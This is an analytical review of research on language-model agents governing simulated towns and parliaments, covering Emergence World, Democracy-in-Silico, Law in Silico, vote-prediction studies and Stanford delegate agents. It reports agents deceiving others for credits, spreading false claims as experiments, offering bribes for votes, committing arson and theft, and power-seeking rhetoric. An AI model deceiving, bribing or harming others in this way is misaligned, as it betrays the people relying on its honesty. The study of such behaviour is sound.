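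Every town began with the same five-article constitution. One article makes voting a duty, and another requires proof of any claimed progress. Any agent can propose an amendment, which passes once 70% of all agents support it and fails as soon as that becomes impossible. The proposer is automatically counted as a yes vote, so in a town of ten, a proposal passes with six more yes votes and fails with four no votes.

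| Town | Voting | Articles added | Agents alive at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour | 32 | 10 |
| Gemini | Moderate number of votes, 55 to 85% in favour | 12 | 10 |
| Mixed | Most votes of any town, about 55% in favour | 15 | 3 |
| Grok | Few proposals, with high approval | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | Some proposals, no votes | 0 | 0 |

The Claude town had no crimes, while the Grok town died out within four days amid fights, thefts and arson. But the violence may not have killed anyone. *Guardrails Between Agents* reports that, judging by the logs, agents in the original towns died from lack of energy, some while they still had credits to spend on recharging. The GPT-5-mini agents also all died, although they committed few crimes. Better laws against violence would probably not have saved the Grok or GPT-5-mini town.

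### Where the laws came from

In the Claude town, agents passed a dozen measures on the first day. *Emergence World* calls this spontaneous, but the prompts had suggested some of the measures' content. The first measure in the paper's example, an "inaction tax", would take credits from stagnant agents. Flora, the agent that proposed it, had been instructed in its role description to push for taxes and redistribution, and the description also said that the economy should punish inaction. Another early law required research claims to be testable, much as the original constitution required proof.

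The agents in the other towns had the same roles and constitution, so the prompts cannot explain why the Claude town passed so many more laws. But because the prompts gave the agents a political programme, the laws are weak evidence of what agents would choose to legislate about without one.

*Emergence World* counts the 32 new articles but does not measure whether agents obeyed them, so their effect is also unclear. In the original towns, nobody punished crimes, and reporting one to the police station had no effect. Approving a new tool for its agents was one of the most direct ways a vote could change a town, but across all five towns, agents added only two tools and used them nine times in total.

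A town could also record a law as carried out when nothing had happened. In the mixed town, where most of the agents had died, the survivors proposed creating a new agent called Lux. The town hall marked the proposal as implemented, but Lux never appeared. The survivors spent several days preparing for Lux's arrival, and two of them published a letter of welcome. Software applied Rehm's laws exactly as written, but in these towns a language model carries out each decision, which adds a step that can fail.

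The researchers later classified a claim about Lux as misinformation, because no such agent existed. But an agent that trusted the town hall's record would have had good reason to believe Lux was real.

Some votes were about serious matters. An earlier blog post about *Emergence World* describes an agent named Mira that cast the deciding vote for its own removal after its relationships and the town's government had broken down. In its diary, Mira called this "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence". Rehm's agents mostly voted against their own removal. They judged a proposed law from a short prompt, whereas Mira had a long history of conflict in its memory. One case is not enough to establish whether that history explains the difference.

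### What 98% approval means

*Emergence World* treats a town as healthy if 55 to 85% of its votes are in favour. It classes a lower share as gridlock and a higher share as rubber-stamping, which is where the Claude town fell.

The researchers chose the range themselves, and evidence from real legislatures does little to support it. Studies of the EU's Council of Ministers have found that it reaches roughly four-fifths of its decisions without recorded opposition, largely because governments bargain before they vote. The US Senate passes most of its bills by unanimous consent. In 2018, China's National People's Congress voted by 2,958 to 2 to abolish presidential term limits. These examples are not directly comparable with a town's share of yes votes, but they show that near-unanimity can come from compromise, uncontroversial business or an assembly that cannot realistically refuse.

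The voting procedure also raised the Claude town's approval rate. A proposal passed automatically at the sixth yes vote, so agents that had not yet voted lost the chance to object. The town averaged 5.7 votes per proposal, which suggests that most votes ended this way. If the same three agents had opposed every law but always tried to vote after it had passed, the town would still have recorded 100% approval. If they had always voted first, each law would have passed by six votes to three, or 67% approval. A town that passes nearly every proposal will therefore have an approval rate well above 55%, however divided it is.

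There is still some reason to suspect that the agents approved proposals without judging them. Their instructions were to weigh each proposal and not vote for everything, yet only about seven of the 332 votes were against. A researcher could test this by submitting a few clearly harmful proposals and seeing whether the agents reject them. It would also help to know how often agents revised drafts after criticism, since a law that has already gone through several compromises should attract few opponents.

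The supposedly healthy range did not correspond to healthy towns either. The Gemini town was inside it, but its crimes kept rising for all 15 days. The mixed town was near the lower edge and lost seven of its ten agents.

Deaths could also have changed how the mixed town's voting rule worked. If only living agents count, a 70% threshold requires all three survivors to agree, because two out of three is 67%. Each survivor would then have had a veto until Lux arrived as a fourth agent, when three votes would have been enough.

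### Lies in a town without crime

The Claude agents committed no crimes, but some of them lied to get credits. An agent would tell several others that it had no credits and would soon shut down, while the town's ledger showed that it still had some.

To find such lies, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash read all 70,489 actions from the five towns and flag possible deception. They then compared the flagged claims with the ledger and other records.

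| Town | Flagged | Wrongly flagged | Impossible to check | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 29 | 0 | 0 | 18, plus 11 in declared experiments |
| Mixed | 28 | 7 | 9 | 12 |
| Gemini | 16 | 3 | 8 | 5 |
| Grok | 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second step was essential because some of the agents the model flagged were truthfully reporting a theft or a fire. A researcher who relied on the model alone would have counted these victims and witnesses as liars.

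The 18 confirmed lies show that agents can be dishonest even in a town without recorded crimes, but they do not show that Claude agents lie the most. One false plea sent to five agents counts as five lies, and the 29 flagged actions came from only about six episodes. The Claude town also kept all ten agents for 15 days, so they had more time to lie than the Grok agents did. Half of the flagged claims in the Gemini town were impossible to check. In the mixed town, Gemini agents told 10 of the 12 confirmed lies and Claude agents told none.

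In the 11 actions that were part of declared experiments, Claude agents coordinated the spread of false claims to see how the others would react. The agents had passed laws on testing claims to make claims more reliable, but those laws rewarded such experiments and so gave some agents a reason to lie. *Emergence World* leaves open whether these actions count as violations. A resident who believed a false claim would probably care little that the law allowed it.

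### Offers for votes

Agents in the Grok town made about 25 offers to buy votes and five offers to pay an agent to harm someone else. However, the researchers confirmed only two vote deals and no completed bribes across all five towns.

In one of the deals, two Grok agents each cast the vote they had promised the other, without any payment. Because agents here had their own proposals to promote, this is a small example of the vote trading that NomicLaw could not clearly show. In the other deal, an agent in the mixed town paid for a vote, but the recipient returned the credits and publicly refused to sell.

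The number is low partly because the researchers counted a purchase only if the voter both received the credits and voted as requested. If a voter accepted an offer and voted yes but was never paid, the offer would have changed the vote without being counted. The result is good evidence that agents rarely paid for votes, but weaker evidence that their offers had no effect.

Agents might also have failed to pay because they lacked the credits, forgot or had died. Each began with only three credits, and the Grok town lasted four days. But poverty is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because agents in Seyedin and colleagues' public goods game had a steady income and still honored only 18% of their private deals.

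### The same models in mixed company

The mixed town had two Claude agents, two GPT-5-mini agents, three Grok agents and three Gemini agents. Some models behaved differently there than in a town of their own. The table shows crimes and threats as a share of all actions.

| Model | In its own town | In the mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
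| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.04% |

*Emergence World* attributes these changes to "normative drift", in which agents adjust to the norms of those around them. It suggests that mostly law-abiding neighbours restrained the Grok agents.

The agents' roles may be part of the explanation. Anchor, one of the ten agents, is assigned to manufacture conflict and use physical confrontations. When *Guardrails Between Agents* rebuilt the town with a newer Grok model, Anchor committed 86 to 90% of all crimes in two of the paper's studies. Anchor ran on Gemini in the original mixed town, so the Grok average there excluded it. Other agents in the original Grok town also committed crimes, including the risk researcher Kade, whose rate was 3.6%. A fair comparison would cover only the three agents that ran on Grok in both towns.

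The change in the Claude agents came from a single episode. Kade had committed no crimes in the Claude town. In the mixed town, where Kade ran on Claude and Flora ran on Gemini, Flora burned Kade's home and the library twice. Kade then threatened Flora once and stole from it twice. The two Claude agents committed no other violations in 8,168 actions.

This shows that a model that behaves well in one setting may not do so in another. It is less clear that Kade had adopted its neighbours' norms, since it attacked only the agent that had burned its home. Agents in the Claude town had no similar reason to retaliate. Adding one scripted arsonist to a town of Claude agents could help separate the two explanations. Provocation would be the better explanation if the Claude agents retaliated only against the arsonist, but if they also began to rob each other, the better explanation would be that they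 had adopted new norms.

### One run for each town

All the town results come from one run that the researchers considered representative. They ran each town several times and report that the general pattern stayed the same while the numbers varied. *Guardrails Between Agents* reports that such variation can be large, with between 2 and 123 crimes across five runs of one study that used the same Grok model and rules. The exact figures for a single town therefore mean little, although a difference as large as the one between the Claude and Grok towns is less likely to be due to chance.

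The four models also differed in tier as well as maker, although the researchers describe them as similar in cost. Claude Sonnet is the middle tier of Anthropic's range, while the other three were their makers' small or fast models, and Grok ran with reasoning switched off. Some of the Claude town's stability might therefore come from using a more capable model. The researchers chose low-cost models because the simulation needs many calls, and the newest or largest models from the same companies could behave differently.

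*Emergence World* argues that the towns settled into a few distinct kinds of society rather than varying along a continuous scale. Five towns are too few to show this, and the researchers assigned the labels themselves and did not follow their own definitions. They define collapse as losing more than half the population before the simulation ends, but they give other labels to the mixed and GPT-5-mini towns, which both meet that definition.

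Enforcing the rules did change the results in *Guardrails Between Agents*, a follow-up published in November 2026 by the developers of the enforcement system it tests. No crimes occurred in runs where software blocked all criminal actions, but punishing agents afterwards did not stop Anchor, which usually committed another crime within about an hour of game time.

### Giving agents a better constitution

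The Emergence World towns all started with the same constitution, so they cannot show whether a different one would have helped. *Democracy-in-Silico* (Srinivasan and Patapati, 2025) varied the constitution and the way agents debated. Its simulated state had ten citizens, four legislators from different parties, a prime minister, a media agent and a mediator. Legislators proposed and debated bills over ten sessions, during which the state faced a 40% budget shortfall and a water shortage.

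The researchers wrote two constitutions for the agents to govern under. One was a minimal charter with basic, weakly enforced rules. The other required legislators and the prime minister to include minorities, state the trade-offs in their decisions and put public welfare first. Agents either debated freely or had a mediator that looked for agreement and drafted compromises. The mediator ran on GPT-4o, and the other agents ran on DeepSeek-R1.

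The personas, designed to make government difficult, included traumatic memories, hidden agendas and words that would make an agent lose its composure. Under the minimal charter, one legislator threatened to cut projects in other members' districts unless they passed a bill.

| Measure | Minimal charter, free debate | Detailed charter, free debate | Detailed charter, mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking score | 1.85 | 0.92 | 0.45 |
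| Policies passed | 2 | 6 | 9 |
| Policy stability | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| Citizen welfare | −0.21 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Polarisation | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.49 |

The detailed charter halved the power-seeking score, and adding the mediator halved it again. Srinivasan and Patapati conclude that well-designed institutions can align a society of AI agents with the public good, even when individual agents have selfish motives.

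This conclusion is too strong, given how power-seeking was measured. A program searched speeches, bills and media reports for language in eight categories, such as calls to ban the opposition from a debate or bypass the legislature, and gave more weight to more serious statements. The detailed charter put principles such as minority participation directly into the legislators' prompts, which very likely changed how they talked. A legislator that described a power grab as a public welfare measure could appear less power-seeking than one that openly threatened its rivals.

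The rise in policies passed is harder to explain as a change of tone, but more laws are not necessarily better. Agents in the Claude town passed many laws with little evidence that these improved anything. Citizen welfare would be the most useful measure if it were calculated from the effects of the laws rather than from how agents described them, but Srinivasan and Patapati do not explain the calculation in enough detail to tell which they used.

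The table also has no version that pairs the mediator with the minimal charter, so the mediator's effect under that charter is unknown. If a mediator alone could bring the score down to 0.5, a constitution would add little. All three versions used first-past-the-post elections, although the design also allowed proportional representation, and each ran with only a few random seeds.

*On the Democratic Society of LLM Agents* gives agents a larger role in making policy. In its simulation, De CivAI, a flood threatens the community, and agents with personalities, emotions and memories discuss whether to build a dam, propose policies and vote on them. The researchers measured the agents' agreeableness and support for the dam, and report that democratic policy-making significantly influenced willingness to cooperate. However, a flood that threatens everyone gives the agents an unusually clear common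 interest. It is also easier to make language-model agents more supportive of a dam than to get a group of them to keep paying for it when some members would rather not.

### Laws without voters

A simulated society can make laws without voting, so a benefit from having laws is not necessarily a benefit of self-government. In *Law in Silico* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a separate language model acts as the legislature. At set intervals, it reviews the lawsuits that agents have filed, looks for cases that no existing law covers, and creates, changes or repeals laws. The agents cannot vote on the laws, but they can influence them by going to court.

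The main experiment simulated a company and three workers in an isolated town over four months. The company tried to maximise its profit by cutting wages, demanding overtime or spending less on safety. The workers could negotiate, sue, strike or damage property. Their welfare score combined cash, working hours, hourly wages and the company's spending on safety.

Average welfare was 58.75 without any legal system and 67.52 when the town began without laws but the legislature could write them. In the first weeks, workers did slightly better without law, because strikes and sabotage forced the company to make concessions. The company then offered individual workers bonuses to break up the protests. It did this eight times over six runs, and in seven of those cases fewer than two workers kept protesting.

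Suing became more useful once the legislature started closing loopholes. The company then looked for other ways to cut costs that no law yet prohibited, and the legislature had to catch up. Wang and colleagues see this as a realistic cat-and-mouse game between companies and regulators.

The gain in welfare is plausible but uncertain. If the reported spread describes differences between runs, the gap between the two averages is about 1.5 times its standard error, so chance could explain it. The legislature's instructions also made it check whether the law sufficiently protected the agents who sued. In a real parliament, the company would have lobbied against such laws and might have won.

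Wang and colleagues tested a corrupt version of something similar, in which rulings and laws that favoured the workers had a 70% chance of being reversed. The workers' lawsuits fell from an average of 7 per run to 3.7, and the company's rose from 0.8 to 4.3. As exploitation grew, the workers turned to protest and sabotage, but new laws suppressed these too, so having a legislature did not in itself protect the workers.

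Their results on punishment also differ from those for Anchor. In a separate test, they gave thousands of agents running on Qwen2.5-72B a single chance to commit a crime. When the prompt stated that serious consequences were likely, none of the agents in the main example country chose to commit one. A threat can therefore be very effective when nothing else in the prompt favours crime. Anchor also received a warning that crimes would be punished, but its role description required conflict, and it treated being reported as further conflict.

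### An assembly absorbed in procedure

Andrew Hall, a political scientist at Stanford, gave agents much more freedom to design their own institutions. He describes this work in *Training AI to Govern for Us*, written with Piper Fleming and Madeleine Mayhew. The agents ran on Claude and had different goals and personalities. In each session they had to divide a fixed pool of tokens too small to meet everyone's demands. They could propose policies, debate, amend and vote, and Hall encouraged them to write a constitution as they went.

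After 12 sessions, the constitution had grown from under 200 words to almost 10,000, about twice the length of the original US Constitution. The agents spent nearly all their time together debating procedural amendments and passed little policy. Their legal language became so dense that they worried they had created loopholes they could no longer track.

One explanation is that writing rules was too easy. The agents gave up nothing to make an amendment, and language models can produce long legal texts with little effort. They did not have to delete an old clause before adding a new one. Human legislators also write complicated rules, but they have limited time, and voters may punish them if they neglect everything else.

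The agents may also have had good reason to care about procedure, since a favourable division of tokens lasts for one session, while a favourable rule can affect every later one. An agent that expects to lose today's vote might therefore do better to argue about how the next vote will work. But this would not explain why the agents kept adding rules they found hard to follow.

Making amendments harder to add would help separate these explanations. If the agents had to give up tokens for each new clause, or keep the constitution under 1,000 words, an assembly that was merely producing text should return to policy. Agents seeking lasting power would still fight over the few clauses they could add. Hall does not report such a test. He also does not report how many times he ran the assembly, so its behaviour may not be typical.

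Both this assembly and the most productive town in *Emergence World* ran on Claude models. These models may be inclined to make rules, but the prompts encouraged legislation in both cases. Rehm's agents also wrote many laws, but those laws affected the game, so voters had a reason to reject bad ones.

### Who should write the constitution

If agents write poor constitutions, a designer could use an automated search to find a better one. *Internal vs. External* compared letting agents deliberate about their own rules with using an evolutionary search to find constitutions that produced good results. It covered 180 runs in three settings: a game about coordinating movement on a grid, a public goods game and a market in which agents trade in pairs.

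The search did significantly better where agents had to act together for a common benefit. Neither method improved the trading market. The first result fits the evidence from the fishery, where agents often failed to pass rules that would have helped them, although a search also has the advantage of testing many constitutions before choosing one.

That advantage disappeared when the researchers changed the multiplier in the public goods game to 0.75, which makes contributions shrink instead of grow. If five agents each put in 10 tokens, the pot falls from 50 to 37.5, and each agent gets back only 7.5. The constitution from the search still forced agents to contribute, and it performed worst of the methods tested.

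A constitution that works well under some conditions can therefore do harm under others if nobody can change it. Agents that govern themselves could in principle notice that they were losing tokens and repeal the rule. A useful next experiment would give agents the constitution from the search, allow them to amend it, and change the multiplier halfway through the game.

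## Agents cast as real legislators

The agents in the simulated towns and assemblies were invented characters, so researchers had no real person's votes to compare with theirs. Because many parliaments publish how each member voted, a researcher can build an agent for a named politician and compare its votes with the politician's own.

### Six senators and two judges

In an early simulation, *Simulating The U.S. Senate*, Baker and Azher (2024) built agents for six members of the Senate Intelligence Committee, including the Republican Marco Rubio and the Democrat Ron Wyden. Each agent's profile contained the senator's name, party and years of service, along with policies and traits that GPT-3.5 had written. Rubio's profile described his policies as "aimed at advancing economic growth and strengthening America's role in the world", which would fit most senators of either party.

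The agents discussed aid to Ukraine and ideas for new bills over three rounds, and could remember what the others had said. A high-school government teacher and a former congressional staffer then rated how believable the debates were, from 0 to 10, over ten runs. Their average scores were 8.1 and 6.8 for the Ukraine debate, and 6.4 and 7.2 for the debate on new bills. These scores are weak evidence of realism, because a speech can be believable even if the real senator would never have given it.

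In the Ukraine debate, the agent playing Rubio called for substantial military aid at once, while the agent playing Wyden raised concerns about needs at home. The researchers then told the agents that Russia was about to overrun Ukraine, and the agents agreed on an emergency package with oversight. Baker and Azher conclude that such simulations could help researchers study what promotes bipartisanship. But they do not report a debate of the same length without the news, so the agents might have reached a compromise anyway.

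The real senators behaved differently. In April 2024, Rubio was one of 15 Republicans who voted against a $95 billion package that included aid to Ukraine, while Wyden voted for it. Rubio had supported earlier aid but objected that this package did not address US border security. The agents discussed only Ukraine, so they could not have reproduced a vote that depended partly on border security.

### Predicting votes in the European Parliament

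In *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament*, Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier (2025) compared agents' votes with 27,770 real decisions by 710 members on 47 proposals from 2024. The most successful persona was a short list of the member's name, gender, age, birthplace, country, national party and European group, which is an alliance of national parties. The agents also read a speech on the proposal from each group's representative, in random order and without the names of speakers or parties. They then voted for or against the proposal, or abstained.

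The researchers measured the agents' accuracy with a weighted F1 score. For each of the three options, F1 combines the share of the agents' predictions of that option that were correct with the share of real votes for it that the agents correctly predicted. The weighted score averages the three F1 scores, giving more weight to options with more real votes. The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, scored 0.793 when it reasoned before voting.

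That score is less impressive than it looks, and it is not the percentage of predictions that were right. About 77% of the real votes were in favour, so a program that always predicts "for" is right about 77% of the time and finds every "for" vote. Its F1 is 0.87 for that option and 0 for the other two, or about 0.67 overall.

Kreutner and colleagues also tested a stronger rule that gives every member of a group the position taken in its representative's speech. A small language model trained on earlier speeches classified each speech as for or against. The table compares the scores by group, from left to right, with members outside any group last.

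| Group | Agents | Position of group's speech | Always "for" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Left | 0.711 | 0.615 | 0.521 |
| Greens | 0.867 | 0.860 | 0.768 |
| Social Democrats | 0.924 | 0.903 | 0.909 |
| Renew (liberals) | 0.900 | 0.892 | 0.901 |
| European People's Party (centre-right) | 0.804 | 0.823 | 0.762 |
| European Conservatives and Reformists | 0.592 | 0.536 | 0.283 |
| Identity and Democracy (far right) | 0.529 | 0.454 | 0.135 |
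| No group | 0.596 | 0.413 | 0.413 |
| All members | 0.793 | 0.762 | 0.666 |

The agents scored high for the Social Democrats and liberals, but this is weak evidence that they understood these politicians, since always predicting "for" does about as well. The agents were more useful for groups that often opposed proposals. Even for one of these, the far-right group, the speech rule did better than the agents, scoring 0.568 when Llama judged the speeches. However, the speech rule had the advantage of using information about which group each speech came from.

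The agents seem to have represented parties more than individual members. A smaller Llama model given only the member's name scored 0.681, barely above the score for always predicting "for". Adding the national party raised this to 0.722, and adding all the other information raised it only to 0.728.

### Why the party line is the test

A simulation can predict 91% of legislators' votes correctly and still do worse than a forecaster who knows only each party's position. Suppose members of a parliament cast 1,000 votes and follow their party on 950 of them. The forecaster gets 950 right by predicting that every member follows the party. A simulation that correctly predicts 20 of the 50 rebel votes, but wrongly predicts rebellion in 60 of the loyal ones, gets 910 right.

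If members had followed their party on only 700 votes, 91% accuracy would be strong evidence that the simulation captured something about individual members. Whether a given accuracy is good therefore depends on party discipline. Researchers should also report how many rebels the simulation correctly identified, since always predicting the party line identifies none.

A forecaster who knew each group's real majority position would probably have beaten the agents, though Kreutner and colleagues did not report this comparison. The Robert Schuman Foundation's *Review of the 9th Legislature of the European Parliament* gives agreement indexes for 2019 to 2024, ranging from 91% for the Greens to 60% for the far-right group. By the usual formula, about 94% of Greens and 73% of far-right members on average chose their group's most common option. The far-right agents' low score is therefore partly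 due to divisions within the real group.

*Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (Yang, Han and Baldwin, 2025) measured the party-line baseline directly on a different set of European Parliament votes. GPT-4o was right 84.2% of the time, compared with 88.3% for a rule that used each group's actual majority on that vote and 65.3% for a rule that used only whether the group had usually voted for or against in the past.

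The model also read the member's own speech on the proposal, which a real forecaster would often not have. Without the speech, its accuracy fell to 50.4%, about the same as guessing. The task was therefore closer to working out a speaker's position than to predicting what a politician would do.

The two studies differ on which politicians are hard to simulate. In Yang, Han and Baldwin's study, GPT-4o correctly predicted 86% of votes by the far-right group but only 66% by the Greens, while Kreutner and colleagues' agents did far better on the Greens than on the far right. The test designs may explain the difference. Yang, Han and Baldwin left out abstentions and used equal numbers of votes for and against. Kreutner and colleagues included abstentions, which their best model almost never predicted, and the far-right group abstained as a bloc more often than any other.

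The most accurate results for the US also lack a party-line comparison. Li, Gong and Jiang (2024) used GPT-4o-mini in *Political Actor Agent* to predict votes in the House of Representatives with about 92% accuracy. Agents for party leaders, committee chairs and other influential members voted first, and the other agents saw those votes before deciding. Accuracy fell from 91.8% to 80.7% when this stage was removed, but only to 90.9% when all information about the member's constituency was removed.

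The agents predicted votes almost as well without any information about constituencies, but a political scientist who read only their explanations could conclude that constituencies mattered a great deal. In one example, an agent supports a commemorative coin for the Marine Corps partly because its district has many military families.

### Had the models seen the votes?

Kreutner and colleagues chose Llama for the European Parliament study because its stated training cutoff was before the earliest vote, on 16 January 2024. They also used the Qwen2.5 model family, which was released after the votes and whose training cutoff is unknown. They think it unlikely that Qwen's training data included the results, because it did slightly worse than Llama. This is weak evidence, since a model could have memorized some results and still do worse overall.

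Even a vote after the cutoff may not be entirely new to a model. The Parliament held its final votes on the Artificial Intelligence Act and the nature restoration law in 2024, but it had already voted on both in 2023, and Llama could have learned the groups' positions from those earlier votes. This is less serious than memorizing the result itself, which models may do with past elections, but it makes the task easier than predicting positions on a new issue.

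Many of the votes in the US study probably predate GPT-4o-mini's training cutoff of October 2023, so the model may have seen them in training. Li, Gong and Jiang therefore swapped the names of legislators with different views and left the rest of their profiles unchanged. Accuracy fell only from 91.8% to 90.1%, so the agents relied mostly on the rest of the profiles. But the profiles drew on Wikipedia pages from March 2024, which could have included information from after the votes.

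### Districts, parties and lobbyists

Researchers can also use a simulation to vary the pressures on legislators and see how their votes change. Onami and colleagues simulated typical members of seven national parliaments rather than named politicians. The simulated legislators ran on four small open models and voted on 100 fictional bills about subjects such as farming, manufacturing and welfare. Each bill would help some industries and harm others, so its effect on a district depended on the local economy.

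Members elected by a district received a rough estimate of the bill's effect there, their party's position, and the instruction that "your district comes first" when the two conflicted. Members elected from a party list were instructed to follow the party unless there was an overwhelming reason not to.

| Model | District members who put the district first in a conflict | List members' votes that followed the party |
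|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 54% | 99% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 43% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29% | 94% |
| Qwen3-14B | 6% | 100% |

Gemma's agents followed constituency interests most closely, but they did so in only about half of the conflicts, even though they were directly instructed to put those interests first. The prospect of re-election is supposed to give politicians that priority, but nobody could vote these agents out, and they poorly imitated a politician who fears losing the next election. With every model, more than 60% of the explanations mentioned constituency interests, local industries or jobs, so Qwen's agents often gave local reasons even though they rarely sided with their district against their party.

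Onami and colleagues found that removing party discipline reversed the outcome of 29% of bills, more than any other change they tried. Party discipline raised the share of bills that became law by 20 percentage points with Gemma but lowered it by 12 points with Qwen, so a researcher's conclusion about whether discipline helps a parliament pass laws could depend on which model they used.

Two groups of lobbyists could also influence the legislators on each bill, one representing the industries that would gain and the other those that would lose. Each group could brief up to 12 legislators on how the bill would affect their district, and could exaggerate the figure it gave them. Without a briefing, Gemma's agents rarely supported bills that would harm their interests, and their support rose as the bills became more favourable. Qwen's agents barely responded to their own interests, and their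 votes depended heavily on which side had briefed them.

The gap between Qwen agents briefed by the winners and those briefed by the losers probably overstates the effect of the briefings, because the lobbyists chose whom to brief and could see each member's party position. If the winners mostly briefed members whose party already supported the bill, those members would have voted for it anyway. This is a particular problem with Qwen agents, which nearly always put the party before the district. Assigning the briefings at random would show how much they changed the votes.

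### What lobbying does to human legislators

Such randomised experiments with human legislators seem to have had much weaker effects on votes. In *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023) worked with three lobbyists in two US state legislatures. Across four experiments, they found no evidence that lobbyists' expertise changed legislators' positions.

Lobbying may have more influence on which bills legislators vote on than on how they vote. *Does Lobbying Affect Bill Advancement?*, a study of three state legislatures, found that lobbying did not win over members of the committees that handled the bills, but strongly predicted which bills reached the agenda. Campaign donations can also help donors meet senior officials. In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, Kalla and Broockman had an organisation request meetings with 191 congressional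 offices. Senior officials were three to four times as likely to attend when the request said the visitors were donors.

A human legislator can check a lobbyist's claim with staff, constituents, colleagues and rival groups, and refuse to meet a lobbyist who has lied before. The simulated legislators in Onami and colleagues' study had only a rough estimate and, in some cases, a warning from a research office that the lobbyist's figure was too high. The simulation may therefore have made lobbying more powerful than it usually is, whichever model the agents used. The simulation would be more realistic if legislators could request independent estimates and remember which lobbyists had misled them.

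### Reproducing a negotiation

A simulation could also try to reproduce the agreement that politicians usually negotiate before a vote. In *Digital Pantheon*, Van Mulders, Bogaert and Van den Poel (2026) simulated the talks that formed the government of Flanders, in Belgium, after the 2019 election. They trained Gemma 3 27B separately on the manifestos of three parties, N-VA, CD&V and Open Vld. An agent for N-VA, the largest party, led four rounds of talks on each of 22 topics and drafted the agreement.

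A language model then compared 2,629 provisions from three runs with the agreement that the real parties had signed. It judged that 9.9% were present in the agreement, 35.9% partly present and 54.2% absent. Many of the absent provisions contained invented budgets, percentages or deadlines. Others got the politics wrong. For example, one strengthened Unia, a Belgian anti-discrimination body, while the real agreement included a plan to leave it. No human experts checked the model's judgments.

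As with votes, these figures need a baseline, because some promises copied from the three manifestos without any negotiation would also match the real agreement. The best evidence that negotiation helped is that 59% of provisions combining several parties' ideas were at least partly present in the real agreement, compared with 53% of those taken intact from one manifesto.

N-VA had the most influence on the agreement in every run, but the design favoured this result. In early tests, a neutral version of the model tended to favour moderate parties when it led the talks. The researchers therefore used the version trained on N-VA's manifesto instead and gave it a measure of each party's bargaining power. The simulation could still help explore possible compromises, but it cannot show that N-VA's influence emerged from the talks.

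### Testing the process behind a vote

An agent can predict that a conservative will oppose a bill without reproducing the reason. The politician might dislike the bill, fear the party leadership or have promised a colleague a vote. The reason may not matter for forecasting the next vote. But if a parliament introduced secret ballots, a member who disliked the bill would still oppose it, while one who feared the leadership might not. To predict the effect of such a reform, a researcher needs agents that respond to the same pressures as politicians.

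Rebellions test this better than ordinary votes do. Kreutner and colleagues' agents disagreed within groups almost as often as real members did, but the study does not report how often the simulated rebels matched the real ones. The researchers point out that the agents faced no consequences for voting against their group. A stronger test would record predictions before a vote, count only the members who broke with their party, and compare the results with a forecast based on each member's past rebellions.

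Researchers could also test whether an agent's votes shift as much as a politician's when the politician changes party, since the person and the district usually stay the same. Members who retire would allow a similar test of how the prospect of re-election affects votes. The prompt should state only that the member is not standing again, not how this should affect the vote. If the real member then voted more independently of the party and the agent did not, the agent would be missing part of how the member decides, even if most of its votes were right.

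Researchers could test bargaining by giving agents the first draft of a bill and the other bills under discussion, then letting them propose amendments and trade support. They could then compare the amendments and coalitions with the real ones. Rubio's vote on Ukraine would be a good case because an agent would need to connect the aid package with the dispute over the border.

None of the studies of simulated legislators described here used the leading models of late 2026. Newer models might predict votes better and follow instructions about districts more reliably, but they might also need more prompting to produce differing answers. Without personas, 19 leading models in Barmettler's study gave the same answers to a Swiss political questionnaire 92.3% of the time on average, compared with 88.6% for politicians from the same party.

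## Agents that vote or speak for real people

A delegate agent is accountable to the person it represents, who can judge whether it did what they wanted. The politicians in the earlier simulations, by contrast, did not ask for their agents and could not correct them. So far, people have mostly tried delegate agents in votes with nothing at stake.

### Ten shareholder votes at Stanford

*Training AI to Govern for Us* describes Hall's 2026 class, in which thirty Stanford undergraduates built delegate agents. The students first voted yes or no on ten real shareholder proposals, without knowing that their votes would be used to test the agents. Each student then discussed their views with Claude, and the software saved their answers in a file that it pasted into their agent's prompt. The agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5.

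Students found different ways to explain themselves to their agents. After about twenty questions, one noticed that the agent kept returning to the same subjects, so she asked it for ten questions that she would find hard. Another told the agent to challenge his answers. A third gave only five answers, but each set out a rule, the evidence to use and the exceptions. A fourth asked the agent what it had assumed about him, and a fifth had it infer her values from newsletters she read.

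On average, the agents matched 62% of their students' votes. The first two students' agents matched all ten. Hall puts the odds of two perfect scores at about 1 in 4,600 if the agents were flipping coins, but the average agent did better than a coin. If every agent matches each vote with probability p, the chance of at least two perfect scores among thirty is

$$P = 1-(1-p^{10})^{30}-30\,p^{10}(1-p^{10})^{29}$$

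If each agent is right 50% of the time, the chance of two perfect scores is about 1 in 2,450. Hall's figure would be right for 22 agents. If each agent is right 62% of the time, the chance is 2.6%, more than 60 times as high. It rises further if some agents are better than others, even when the average is still 62%. For example, if half are right 74% of the time and half 50%, the chance is about 17%.

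The perfect scores suggest that some agents matched their students better than others, but they are weak evidence that the two students' methods work better, because some people are easier to predict, such as a student who supports every environmental proposal. A fair test would assign the methods to students at random and use new proposals.

The average of 62% should also be compared with a better baseline than a coin flip. If 65% of the class took the more popular side on a typical proposal, a program that gave that answer for everyone would match 65% of the votes without any information about individual students. Hall does not report the actual share, or how often students would have repeated their own answers, although he notes that they were often unsure what they thought.

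### Selling votes and paying allies

The class then put the agents in a virtual chamber to vote on the three proposals that had divided the students most. Each agent had 100 tokens and could offer them to other agents for their votes. If an agent accepted, the software enforced the deal, even if the seller later decided to vote differently. Students could read their agent's reasoning but could not overrule it.

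One agent sold its vote on the proposal its student cared about least, then spent tokens on the other two proposals. The student felt this part of the run best matched his preferences. Nobody had told the agent to trade votes according to importance, but Hall acknowledges that this behavior may have been a fluke.

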